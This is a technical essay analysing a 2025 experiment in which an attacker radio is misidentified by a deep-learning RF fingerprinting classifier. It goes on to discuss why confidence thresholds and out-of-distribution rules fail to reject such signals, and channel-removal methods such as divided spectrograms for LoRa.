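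## The 2025 laboratory attack: replayed and imitated WiFi frames

Access control requires rejecting transmitters that were not in the training data. Cao, Adhikari and colleagues tested whether a neural network could do this in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, posted in July 2025 and later published at the military communications conference MILCOM. They trained a network to recognise four radios. Another radio then sent the same WiFi frame as those four, without imitating their hardware, and the network identified it as device 4 in 98.06% of cases. The team concludes that the network had mixed hardware traits with features of the surroundings and of the frame. Their results are good evidence that the frame mattered, but weak evidence about the surroundings.

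### Six radios in a laboratory

The team used six software-defined radios of the same model. Four were legitimate transmitters, and one was the access point, the receiver that controls which devices can join the network. The sixth belonged to the attacker, whom the paper calls Eve, and was about two metres from the access point. The radios were up to 18 metres apart indoors, and no transmitter had a direct line of sight to a receiver.

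Eve has ordinary equipment. She can transmit, and she can listen to the legitimate transmitters while the access point collects its training data and afterwards. She can't control the channel between a legitimate transmitter and the access point or add false data to the training set. The paper considers two attacks. In a replay attack, Eve records legitimate transmitters during the training phase and retransmits the recordings later. In naive impersonation, she sends correctly formatted frames from her own transmitter.

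Each frame contained a header, check bits and a payload. The team made one group of recordings with random payloads and another in which all four transmitters repeated the same frame. The access point and Eve each recorded three sets of eight million IQ samples per transmitter. At the stated rate of 192,000 samples a second, each set lasts about 42 seconds. The team repeated the recordings two hours later, and used the first round for training and the second for testing.

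The network was a small closed-set classifier with four convolutional layers of 40 filters each, followed by three fully connected layers. Its input was a window of 256 IQ samples, or 1.3 milliseconds of signal.

The sampling rate limits what the network could have learned. Unless the stated rate is a misprint, the recordings cover at most 192 kHz, while ordinary WiFi is 20 MHz wide. The samples are 5.2 microseconds apart, but an ordinary WiFi symbol lasts only four. Either the transmitters sent their frames about a hundred times more slowly than usual, or the access point recorded only a narrow part of the band.

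Echoes leave little structure in such a narrow band. An echo that travels 30 metres further than another arrives 100 nanoseconds later, so the phase difference between them changes by only about 7 degrees across the band. Two equally strong copies with this delay, as in the earlier example, produce nulls 10 MHz apart, which is more than 50 times the width of the band. So the network could hardly have recognised a position by its pattern of nulls, the way a network can with full-width WiFi.

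A clock offset, however, is much easier to detect at this rate. An offset of one part per million at 5.78 GHz is 5,780 cycles a second, which rotates the signal's phase by almost 11 degrees from one sample to the next, compared with a tenth of a degree at 20 million samples a second. The paper describes the network's input as raw IQ samples and mentions no correction for the offset.

### Random frames two hours later

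With random frames, the network reached 99.95% accuracy in training. Two hours later and at a different location, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it identified 98.71% of device 4's signals as device 3's.

Cao and colleagues consider the consistency of this error a security problem, because an attacker may be able to exploit a predictable mistake. But a consistent error can have a simple cause, such as clock drift. Suppose the network relies mainly on the clock offset, and that in training device 3 has an offset of 0.4 parts per million and device 4 has 0.9. The network puts the boundary at about 0.65. If device 4's offset has drifted to 0.5 two hours later, the network will identify nearly all of its signals as device 3's, because they all share the same offset.

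Earlier studies had blamed such errors on similar channels. For example, device 4's new channel might resemble device 3's old one. To check this, the team computed correlations between the channels in the training data, the later test data and Eve's recordings. The coefficients were well below 0.5, so the team rejected this explanation and attributed the error to the network's failure to generalise. This describes the problem more than it explains it, because it doesn't identify the feature that changed.

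The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Across such a narrow band, two channels differ mainly by a constant factor. If the team subtracted each channel's average before correlating, it may have compared little more than noise. Even if the channels were unrelated, other things could have changed in two hours, including the clock offsets and the state of the radios.

The payloads may also have changed. The team generated its frames with GNU Radio, a free software toolkit for building radios. GNU Radio's documentation page *Random Source* describes a component that draws one list of random values, 1,000 by default, and repeats it. If the team used this component, each transmitter probably sent its own list hundreds of times in every 42-second recording. The network could then have learned the lists, much as the aircraft network learned addresses, and new lists two hours later would explain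 the drop in accuracy. This is only a possibility, because the paper does not describe how the team produced the random payloads, and GNU Radio recommends a different component whose output practically never repeats.

### Did Eve transmit her recordings?

In the replay attack on the same network, Eve used the recordings she had made while the access point was collecting its training data. The paper reports an overall success rate of 95.96%, with rates above 95% for devices 2, 3 and 4.

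It is unclear whether Eve's radio transmitted these recordings. The paper says she replayed them, but it describes the attack data as samples from her own receiver and lists no recording of a replay arriving at the access point. The team may have passed Eve's files straight to the neural network. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) call this direct injection, as opposed to an over-the-air attack, and say that most earlier studies of attacks on fingerprinting relied on it.

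The difference is easier to follow in symbols. As before, $T$ is a transmitter's distortion and $h$ is a channel, while $R$ is the distortion in a receiver. The subscripts are $d$ for a legitimate device, $A$ for the access point and $E$ for Eve. Leaving out noise, the three possible signals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_A &= R_A(h_{dA} * T_d(x)) && \text{(training)}\\
y_E &= R_E(h_{dE} * T_d(x)) && \text{(Eve's recording)}\\
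y_{\text{replay}} &= R_A(h_{EA} * T_E(y_E)) && \text{(a real replay)}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the team tested $y_E$, Eve's transmitter did not affect the result. The 95.96% would then measure how the network responds to legitimate devices' signals captured by a second receiver, which is closer to the WiSig receiver test than to an attack.

A real replay is harder because the signal passes through Eve's hardware twice. We can estimate the effect roughly by ignoring channels and offsets and adding the small mirror-image terms. A legitimate signal then arrives with a mirror image of weight $\beta_d + \beta_A$, and a replayed one has two additional terms, one from Eve's receiver and one from her transmitter. If all these terms vary independently from radio to radio with standard deviation $b$, the sum of Eve's two terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, as does the difference between two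 legitimate devices. A replay therefore shifts this part of the fingerprint by about as much as one device typically differs from another. Albousayri and Hamdaoui report that this problem limited how well the attacks worked in early replay studies.

The clock offset, however, can survive a replay. Eve's file contains an offset of $f_d - f_E$, the difference between the device's carrier frequency and her own. If she retransmits the file with the same oscillator, the signal leaves her antenna at

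$$f_E + (f_d - f_E) = f_d$$

Eve's own frequency error cancels if her oscillator has not drifted between recording and replay, so the access point measures the offset it expects from device $d$. The replay also preserves the payload. If Eve did transmit her recordings, a success rate of 95.96% would therefore suggest that the network relied more on features such as the offset and payload than on the flaws that a replay distorts.

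It is also unclear what the 95.96% success rate measures. If any legitimate name counted as a success, a closed-set classifier would have scored 100%. The rate must measure something narrower, perhaps how often the network assigned a replayed signal to the device that originally sent it.

If that is what it measures and the team used direct injection, the result is evidence against the surroundings being the main shortcut. Eve recorded the same transmissions as the access point at the same time, so the payload and the state of the transmitters were identical in both recordings, but the channels differed. A wavelength at 5.78 GHz is about 5 centimetres, so two metres is nearly 40 wavelengths, far enough for the echoes to combine quite differently. A network that still works after this change but fails two hours later seems to depend on something other than the channel.

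### Repeated frames and Eve's own transmitter

When all four transmitters repeated the same frame, the trained network still recognised them reliably in the recordings made two hours later. The team then tried naive impersonation, in which Eve sent either the repeated frame or random frames from her own transmitter. The table shows how often the network identified her as each legitimate device:

| Eve sends | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
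|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated frame | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| Random frames | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

Both rows add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because a closed-set classifier assigns every signal to a known device. An access point that admits every device classified as known would therefore let Eve in whatever she sends. The team also tried a confidence threshold, but it rejected only a minority of her signals. The new finding is that nearly all of Eve's replayed frames were assigned to the same device.

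This matters if the access point compares the network's output with the identity a device claims. With the repeated frame, Eve can then claim to be device 4 and pass 98% of the time. With random frames, her best choice is device 3, which works 48% of the time. If the access point required five windows in a row to match the claim, and the windows were independent, Eve would pass with probability $0.9806^5 \approx 0.91$ using the repeated frame, but only $0.4803^5 \approx 0.03$ using random ones. Windows from one transmitter are not independent, so these numbers are a rough guide. Eve would also have to find out which device she resembles, but with four devices she needs at most four guesses.

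A consistent answer does not prove that the network learned the wrong features. Suppose a network measures only the gain mismatch between the I and Q branches, a genuine hardware trait. If the legitimate devices have mismatches of 1, 2, 3 and 4% and Eve's radio has 4.3%, the network will identify her as device 4 nearly every time, because her hardware is the same in every frame and device 4 is always the closest match. Even an ideal fingerprinting network would do this if it could not reject unknown devices.

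Comparing the two rows is more informative, because the paper appears to use the network trained on repeated frames for both and reports no change in Eve's equipment or position. With random frames, the most common answer changed from device 4 to device 3, and the answers became much less consistent, with their entropy rising from 0.14 to 1.47 bits out of a possible 2. A network that recognized only the hardware would have given much the same answers in both cases, so this one responded to the frame.

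Unlike the aircraft address, the frame alone could not serve as a shortcut for identifying the transmitter, because all four legitimate devices sent the same frame. The network probably learned how each radio distorts that particular waveform. For example, if one radio flattens the tallest peak of the repeated frame by 1%, the network can identify that radio by the height of the peak. In a random frame, the height at the same point depends mostly on the payload, so it no longer helps much in identifying the radio.

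### The surroundings as an explanation

Cao and colleagues argue that the network also learned the surroundings of the access point. Because the access point never moves, signals from different transmitters are likely to reach it over some of the same paths. The team says the network recognises a legitimate device by its hardware even when the channel has changed, but when Eve transmits with unfamiliar hardware, it responds to the familiar surroundings and confidently identifies her as a legitimate device.

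This could explain why the network is confident, but not why it chooses device 4. Suppose that the score for device $k$ is the sum of a hardware part and a surroundings part:

$$z_k = u_k(\text{hardware}) + v_k(\text{surroundings})$$

If the surroundings are the same for all four devices, $v_k$ is a fixed number for each $k$. With equal amounts of data from every device, making one of these numbers larger than the others does little to lower the training loss. The hardware part would then determine which of the four names the network chooses. Real networks can combine information about hardware and surroundings in more complicated ways, so the team's explanation remains possible, but the team has not shown that such a combination occurred.

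The narrow band is another difficulty for the paper's explanation. At 192 kHz, a few indoor paths merge into little more than a single strength and a single phase. The paper supports its explanation by saying that three to five paths dominate in typical surroundings, but one of the two studies it cites for this measured ultra-wideband signals, which are thousands of times wider.

The surroundings can still affect how noisy each recording is. Suppose one transmitter's signal reaches the receiver with 100 times the power of the noise and another's with 10 times. After the team scales both recordings to the same total power, noise makes up about 1% of the first and 9% of the second. A network could use this difference to tell a near transmitter from a distant one. Eve was two metres from the access point, so her signal may have been cleaner than most, and the network may have matched her with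 a legitimate device whose signal was also clean.

The team standardised each device's samples using an average and a spread computed from that device's samples alone. In operation, however, an access point can't look up the right values for a signal until it knows which device sent it, which is what the network is supposed to find out. The access point could compute them from the incoming signal instead, but the team doesn't report whether it did this for Eve. If the team used values from a legitimate device, Eve's signals may have come out unusually strong or weak, which could have affected the result. Subtracting the average also removes part of the DC offset, one of the hardware traits the network was meant to learn.

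The team's main evidence that the network had partly learned the hardware is that it recognised the legitimate devices after a change of place, but the place may not have changed. According to the text, the training and test recordings of repeated frames came from significantly different locations, yet the list of data sets gives both the same location label, $l_4$. This may be a typing error, because no data set has the label $l_3$. If it is not, the test covered only a two-hour gap. The better result with repeated frames could then simply mean that nobody had moved the transmitters, because the random-frame test changed both the time and the place. The channel correlations in the paper don't resolve this, because they cover only the random-frame recordings.

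The team also cites the network's confident answers on Eve's recordings of the repeated frames as evidence for its explanation. This evidence, too, depends on whether Eve transmitted those frames. If she did not, the recordings contain the hardware traits of legitimate devices, and their signals never travelled to the access point. The recordings therefore could not show how the network reacts to unfamiliar hardware in familiar surroundings.

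### Testing the surroundings separately

None of the experiments varied only the surroundings. An easy way to do this would be to have Eve send the repeated frame from ten positions, then put a different radio in each one. If the network's answer changes with the position, the surroundings matter, and if it changes with the radio, the hardware matters.

Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) used a set-up that would give even more control. To study attacks on satellite fingerprinting in *SATversary*, they sent signals over a cable from one software-defined radio to another through a channel emulator, a device that adds chosen echoes and losses to a signal. They compared a rural channel with a clear line of sight, a dense urban channel without one, and a plain cable. The attacker's transmitter stays in the experiment throughout, so the results include any distortion it adds. With the same equipment,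 a team could repeat Eve's attack through one channel after another while changing nothing else.

More radios would also help. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric warn in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (2020) that a single evaluation does not support general conclusions about fingerprinting, because hardware and channels both vary at random, so they report statistics over several choices of transmitters. The 2025 paper gives results for one attacking radio, although six radios allow 30 choices of attacker and access point. Results for one attacker cannot show how often an outsider would be mistaken so consistently for a legitimate device.

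### What the attack means for a fingerprinting system

Even so, in the naive attack the network took Eve for the same legitimate device almost every time, without her copying anyone's hardware or knowing anything about the network's weights. A designer therefore can't assume that a network will give random answers to unknown transmitters, or that checking the claimed identity will keep them out.

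The result also complicates the usual way to stop networks from identifying devices by message content, which is to give them only the preamble. A preamble is public, so an attacker can send it too. Eve got her most consistent result with this kind of signal, a fixed waveform that the network had been trained on. *FID* (2019) similarly objects that if a system always examines the same part of a signal, an attacker can record that part once and replay it. Random payloads are not an obvious solution either, since the network trained on them confused device 4 with device 3 after two hours.

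The attack does not meet Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of forgery, which requires an attacker to succeed repeatedly and controllably across different packets, times, channels and receiver states. Eve succeeded across many packets, but the paper does not report whether she could do it again on another day or from another position. She also could not control which device she resembled. Neither kind of frame would have helped her gain device 2's access rights, for example, because the network identified her as device 2 in fewer than 1% of cases.

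## Why rejecting low-confidence outputs does not stop the attack

An engineer can make a closed-set classifier reject signals without retraining it by applying a rule to its outputs or internal features, which is called post-processing. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. For example, the access point treats the sender as unknown if the largest softmax value is below 0.95. Cao and colleagues tried this threshold against Eve's naive impersonation in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, and most of her signals still got through.

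### What the threshold rejected

According to the paper's table, the threshold rejected 21.19% of Eve's signals when she sent the repeated frame and 5.13% when she sent random frames. The paper's text reverses these two figures.

The table also lists how the network divided her signals among the four devices. These shares add up to 100% without the rejected signals, so they must be shares of the accepted ones. Device 4 received 99.52% of the accepted repeated frames. The proportion of all her repeated frames that passed as device 4 is therefore

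$$(1 - 0.2119) \times 0.9952 = 0.784$$

if the table is right, and

$$(1 - 0.0513) \times 0.9952 = 0.944$$

if the text is right.

The results for random frames suggest that the text is right. Without the threshold, the network assigned 48.03% of Eve's random frames to device 3. With it, device 3 received 52.4% of the accepted ones. If the threshold rejected 5.13% of the random frames, device 3 received 49.7% of all of them, which is impossible because a threshold can only remove signals from a class, not add them. If it rejected 21.19%, device 3 received 41.3%, which is possible. Assuming both sets of results come from the same recordings and the same trained network, Eve passed as device 4 with about 94% of her repeated frames, compared with 98% without the threshold. Even if the figure were 78%, she could send another frame whenever the access point rejected one.

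The paper describes the rejection rate for legitimate devices as low but gives no figure. The threshold is hard to judge without one, because a rule that rejects everyone also keeps out every attacker. The team also reports only one threshold. A stricter one might have rejected many more of Eve's signals but few more legitimate ones, or it might have rejected both about equally.

### A stranger in the two-feature example

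The earlier example with devices A and B shows how a classifier can assign very high confidence to an outsider. The best classifier there uses the log-odds $L = 200c + 20s$, where $c$ is the channel feature and $s$ is the hardware feature.

Suppose a stranger transmits from close to A's position, so that $c$ has A's average value of +1, with hardware that gives $s = -0.3$. This value is four standard deviations from A's average of 0.1 and two from B's average of −0.1, so the hardware fits neither device well. The log-odds are nevertheless

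$$L = 200 \times 1 + 20 \times (-0.3) = 194$$

A confidence of 0.95 requires log-odds of only $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, and 0.999999 requires only 13.8. The confidence would fall below 0.95 only if the stranger's hardware feature were below −9.85, almost 100 standard deviations from A's average.

The softmax confidence compares A only with B, and the channel makes A far more probable than B. Other scores avoid this comparison. One of them is the energy score, which Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, use to detect unknown transmitters:

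$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A high energy suggests that a signal resembles none of the known devices. In the earlier softmax example, the class scores 4, 1, 0 have an energy of −4.07 and the scores −10, −13, −14 have an energy of 9.93, so the energy score can distinguish the two.

Rejecting packets by their energy does not help with this stranger, because its channel raises the score for A as much as A's own channel does. If the network's scores are $L/2$ for A and $-L/2$ for B, the stranger's energy is about −97, which is within the range of A's own packets, which average −101 and vary by about 10.

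A rule that measures a packet's distance from A's average in both features would reject the stranger. A limit of about three standard deviations accepts 99% of A's packets, and the stranger's packet is four standard deviations away. But this rule needs $s$ as a separate number. If the network passes on only $L$, the stranger's packet looks like an ordinary one from A.

### A limit on rules that use the network's features

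The same reasoning applies to any rule based on a network's features $z$, whether these are its final scores or the outputs of an earlier layer. Let $P$ be the distribution of $z$ for legitimate signals and $Q$ its distribution for the attacker's signals. A rule accepts a signal when $z$ lies in some set $S$, so it accepts a proportion $P(S)$ of the legitimate signals and $Q(S)$ of the attacker's. The difference has an upper limit:

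$$P(S) - Q(S) \le \max_{S'} \left|P(S') - Q(S')\right| = \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the distance is 0.2, for example, a rule that accepts 95% of legitimate signals must also accept at least 75% of the attacker's.

Further processing cannot increase this distance. Suppose an engineer computes new features $z' = g(z)$ and accepts a signal when $z'$ lies in a set $S'$. Any such rule is also a rule on $z$, because it accepts the signal when $g(z)$ lies in $S'$. The same argument applies to each layer of the network, so no rule on $z$ can use information the network discarded before producing $z$.

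In the two-feature example, suppose the stranger's packets vary as much as A's. For two normal distributions with the same spread and averages $d$ standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With both features, $d$ is 4 and the distance is 0.95. With only $L$, the averages are 202 and 194 and the standard deviation is about 20, so $d$ is 0.4 and the distance is 0.16. Any rule on $L$ that accepts 95% of A's packets must then accept at least 79% of the stranger's. The recording contained enough information to tell A and the stranger apart, but the network added the hardware feature to a much noisier number.

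Averaging $L$ over 100 independent packets reduces its standard deviation to 2, which makes a gap of 8 easy to detect. However, a shift of only 0.04 in A's own channel feature also changes $L$ by 8, so this works only if the channel stays extremely steady.

We cannot tell from the limit how far apart Eve's signals and the legitimate ones were in the 2025 network. The 256 outputs of that network's last hidden layer may have contained enough information to reject her. Cao and colleagues conclude that post-processing alone cannot fix the vulnerability, but a result from one threshold on one network does not prove this. The limit also does not apply to a separate detector that receives the raw signal.

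### Image classifiers with a known shortcut

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Most research on it uses images, where experimenters can choose the shortcut. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 70% of waterbirds appeared over water and 70% of landbirds over land. They then gave it pictures of water and land without the birds, which share the confound with the training data but belong to neither class, much like a signal from Eve. For comparison, they used unrelated pictures, such as house numbers.

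In another task, the network had to recognise grey hair, and most grey-haired people in the training data were men. The pictures that shared the confound were of bald men. The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures five rules accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones:

| Rule | Birds: same background | Birds: unrelated pictures | Hair: bald men | Hair: unrelated pictures |
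|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.68% | 47.53% | 83.70% | 22.60% |
| ODIN, an adjusted softmax score | 77.25% | 34.06% | 81.07% | 11.49% |
| Energy | 74.22% | 37.35% | 71.28% | 13.94% |
| Mahalanobis distance from class averages | 69.35% | 0.80% | 78.75% | 2.33% |
| Gram matrices (products of features) | 58.25% | 0.65% | 81.21% | 3.11% |

The last two rules, which use the network's internal features, rejected almost all unrelated pictures but accepted most of the pictures that shared the confound. Testing only with unrelated outsiders would therefore have made these rules look far safer than they are. In a third task, with coloured digits, however, the Gram rule accepted only 4.33% of the pictures that shared the confound, so the features must have kept enough information to reject them.

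Ming and colleagues also prove that for any confidence level below 1, some input reaches that level through the confound alone. Their model uses normally distributed features. The best weight for each feature is $2\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the feature's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. This formula gives the weights of 200 and 20 in the example with devices A and B.

Their experiments show less clearly how much of the problem comes from training on a shortcut. With the energy score, the network accepted 59.89% of the empty backgrounds even when background and bird type were unrelated in training, and 74.39% when the two matched 90% of the time. The standard deviation between training runs was about 12 percentage points, so the increase is not much larger than chance variation. The network also classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, which is better evidence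 that it used the background.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, estimated the lowest error a rule could achieve using a network's features. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information a real detector would not have. On a difficult set of images, even the largest network's features left more than 5% error, measured as the chance of ranking a familiar image as more suspicious than an unfamiliar one. A nonlinear rule might do better, so the lowest possible error could be smaller than this estimate.

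In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it with dogs. The Mahalanobis rule had a probability of only 0.537 of ranking a dog as more unusual than a familiar image. The network could distinguish cats from vehicles using features that are not much use for distinguishing cats from dogs, so training did not require it to learn better ones. Likewise, a fingerprinting network that can identify its devices by their clock offsets does not have to learn about their amplifiers.

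Even when the features contain the right information, the engineer may not know which ones to use. Li and colleagues selected the most useful feature directions for a particular set of outsiders, which improved the Mahalanobis rule by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best selection for one set made detection of other sets worse.

### Familiar features in an unfamiliar signal

These rules work quite well on many ordinary tests. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest that this is because such detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one of their networks, an image from a known class activated about ten features above a chosen level, while an image from a new class activated about six. For the image that another network scored as least familiar, about 83% of the drop in the highest class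 score came from weaker activation of features that normally indicate an object of that class.

If the hypothesis also holds for radio, the repeated frame should help Eve get past a threshold, because it contains the waveform the network learned. Random frames lack this waveform, so the threshold should reject more of them. The rejection rates given in the paper's text are consistent with this.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that, if the hypothesis is correct, detectors that rely only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of new features that the network represents poorly. For example, Eve's amplifier might have a distortion that none of the four legitimate radios has. This distortion would be good evidence against her, but the network was never trained to detect it.

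### Rejecting unknown radios

An open-set radio system identifies known devices and rejects unknown ones. In their 2020 study of transmitter authorisation, Hanna and colleagues compared five open-set and anomaly-detection methods on WiFi preambles from 163 commercial transmitters spaced one metre apart in a grid. They recorded on five days and kept the last day's recordings for testing.

The most successful method gave the network a separate yes-or-no output for each authorised transmitter. The system rejects a signal if every output is below its threshold. Unlike softmax values, which must add up to one, these outputs can all be low at once. After training on recordings of ten authorised transmitters and 50 known outsiders, the method separated authorised transmitters from new outsiders with 98% accuracy on the training days and 80% on the last day.

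Accuracy here is the average of the proportion of authorised signals accepted and the proportion of outsiders' signals rejected. Hanna and colleagues found that the rejection rate for outsiders hardly changed on the new day. An average of 98% means that this rate was at least 96% to begin with. If it stayed in that range, the system accepted only about 60 to 64% of authorised signals on the last day. Training on more days reduced these false rejections.

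Each transmitter had its own place in the grid, so the outsiders differed from the authorised transmitters in position as well as hardware. A network that recognised positions would therefore have rejected the outsiders too. Once the channels changed, it would also have begun to reject authorised transmitters, while the outsiders' signals would still have matched none of the positions it had learned. A change in the hardware's state between days could produce the same pattern, so the results don't show whether the network used position or hardware. They also provide little evidence about an attacker like Eve, who deliberately sends a signal with familiar features.

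The largest network in the study was the best at telling authorised transmitters apart, but it was worse than some smaller networks at detecting outsiders. Changing which transmitters were authorised also changed the median detection accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

### Radio results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved the rules and how engineers set them. Engineers tune many detectors on examples of outsiders, but an operator rarely has recordings of future attackers. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi found that detectors tuned without such examples did about as well on POWDER, a public radio dataset, as those tuned with real ones. Their rules reshape the features before computing the energy, for instance by capping unusually large values. The rules leave the trained network unchanged, so the total variation limit still fully applies.

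They also want a detector to flag known transmitters whose signals have changed, because the network may no longer classify these correctly. The flag is a sensible warning to the operator, but in access control it means turning away legitimate devices, as happened on the last day of the 2020 study. Replacing the receiver may cause similar problems. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) argues that a new receiver changes both the features and the confidence values, so the old rejection thresholds may become unreliable.

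One way to handle drift is to keep adjusting the threshold. In their ship study, Abdul Razak and colleagues judge a whole stream of bursts at a controlled false-alarm rate and update the threshold using genuine traffic. *Dynamic and Open-Set RF Fingerprinting and Localization in Crowded Indoor Environments* (2026) also combines evidence over time. Its detector compares each new measurement with a reference set from legitimate devices and adds up the signs of abnormality. Only sequences that stay below the threshold go on to the classifier. This rule is stronger than a threshold on single outputs, but it still uses features learned from channel measurements.

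Some teams report good rejection of unknown radios. Cai, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting Identification*, combine a classifier with a Siamese network, which compares two signals. They report excellent detection of unauthorised devices, but this was in simulations. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) describes a system that detects such devices better overall than conventional networks. The system uses spectrograms designed to be independent of the channel, so its advantage may come from this processing as much as from the rejection rule.

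### A separate detector on the raw signal

A separate detector can use information that the classifier has discarded, but its designer still has to find a rule that separates attackers from legitimate devices. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the out-of-distribution data. An attacker could, in principle, send only signals that a given detector accepts.

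One common choice is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and tries to reconstruct it. It learns only from legitimate signals, and a large reconstruction error suggests an outsider. In the 2020 study, an autoencoder was the most accurate method with three authorised transmitters, but it got worse as their number grew. Hanna and colleagues think it learned to reconstruct WiFi signals in general, including those of outsiders. Abdul Razak and colleagues cite another study in which the results of this kind of detection depended mainly on the point at which the receiver's signal was sampled.

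Another option is to model how probable each signal is under normal conditions and reject improbable ones. Li and colleagues show why a more accurate model may not be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and +2 as equally probable, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left would rank the inputs correctly, because it rates larger values as less probable.

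Training with known outsiders gives the detector examples of what to look for, and in the 2020 study it improved every method that could use such data. However, Li and colleagues found that an extra class for outsiders works well only if the outsiders in training resemble those the system meets later. They also found that training a network to be uncertain about outsiders reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Such a loss would be a serious problem in radio, where the channel keeps changing.

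To detect an attacker like Eve, the detector should be trained on outsiders that send the same frame as the legitimate devices from the same positions. In the two-feature example, this means adding outsiders whose channel feature is near +1 or −1 and whose hardware feature takes many values. The channel then no longer distinguishes outsiders from legitimate devices, so the detector has to use the hardware. The 2020 recordings could not provide such outsiders because no two transmitters shared a position.

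## Signal processing and training methods that remove the channel

No rule applied to a network's features can recover information that the network has discarded, so many engineers remove the channel from the signal before the network receives it, or train the network to ignore the channel. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, Cao and colleagues conclude that secure fingerprinting requires carefully designed preprocessing, but they did not test any. Other teams have tested several methods beyond the offset compensation, equalisation and augmentation in the WiFi experiment, mostly to see whether a network still recognises known devices in new places.

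### Dividing one spectrum by the next

The best-known method is the channel-independent spectrogram, which *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa* proposed in 2021. An ordinary spectrogram shows how the frequencies in a signal change over time. The receiver cuts the signal into short, overlapping segments and computes each segment's spectrum, which becomes one column of the spectrogram. In the LoRa system, each column covers 256 microseconds and starts 128 microseconds after the previous one.

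Indoor echoes arrive within a fraction of a microsecond of each other, so their effect on a column is almost a simple multiplication. If $X_m(f)$ is the spectrum of segment $m$ as it leaves the transmitter, the receiver gets $H(f)X_m(f)$. The channel $H$ hardly changes in 128 microseconds, so dividing each column by the one before it removes the channel:

$$\frac{H(f)X_2(f)}{H(f)X_1(f)} = \frac{X_2(f)}{X_1(f)}$$

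For example, suppose that at some frequency a transmitter sends a signal of strength 2 in the first segment and 3 in the second. In a room that halves the signal's strength at this frequency, the receiver measures 1 and 1.5. In a room that lets 80% through, it measures 1.6 and 2.4. In both rooms, the second measurement is 1.5 times the first.

The division also removes part of the fingerprint. If the transmitter's own filter lets through 90% of this frequency, the signal leaves the antenna with strengths 1.8 and 2.7, and the ratio is still 1.5. Another device whose filter lets through 95% gives the same ratio again. A fixed filter multiplies every column by the same factor, just as the channel does, so division can't remove one and keep the other. (It also removes the receiver's filter, which is welcome.)

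The ratio preserves flaws that affect the two columns differently. For example, I/Q imbalance adds a faint mirror image that depends on what the transmitter is sending at the opposite frequency at that moment. If the mirror image adds nothing in the first segment and 0.06 in the second, the ratio becomes 1.53 in every room.

This only works if neighbouring columns differ. A LoRa preamble is suitable because it consists of chirps, tones that sweep steadily across the band. If a preamble repeated the same short waveform in every segment, $X_2$ would equal $X_1$ and every ratio would be 1, which would remove the fingerprint along with the channel. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* mentions this limitation and also that the method ignores the signal's phase.

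The LoRa team trained its network on 30 devices in a home, half a metre from the receiver, then tested it in an office building with the same receiver. The tests were hardest when someone carried the devices around. In those tests, a network trained on ordinary spectrograms identified only 55.90% of packets in an office and 49.40% in a meeting room. Dividing the spectrogram columns and adding simulated channels to the training data raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

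Both steps were necessary. Without simulated channels, the divided spectrograms gave 78.80% accuracy at the location farthest from the receiver. The team attributes the errors to noise, which the division amplifies wherever the earlier column is weak. With simulated channels but no division, the network did not learn.

Echoes mattered a great deal even though these signals are only 125 kHz wide, narrower than those in the 2025 attack. When two echoes nearly cancel, a small change in their relative phase across the band can have a large effect on their sum. Suppose two equally strong copies arrive 300 nanoseconds apart and are 170 degrees out of phase at the centre of the band. Their sum then ranges from about 6% of one copy's strength at one edge of the band to 29% at the other. The argument that echoes leave little structure in a narrow band therefore has exceptions.

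The LoRa system was also sensitive to antenna direction. When the team turned the transmitters' antennas from vertical to horizontal after enrolment, accuracy was 85.50% at one location and 71.10% at another. At the first location, the system misclassified nearly all packets from one device as coming from another, a consistent error like the one Cao and colleagues found with raw samples. With horizontal antennas for both enrolment and testing, accuracy between the two locations was above 93%. In the simple model, turning an antenna changes only $H$, which should cancel. The signal may have become weaker and therefore noisier, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

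### Features from the power amplifier

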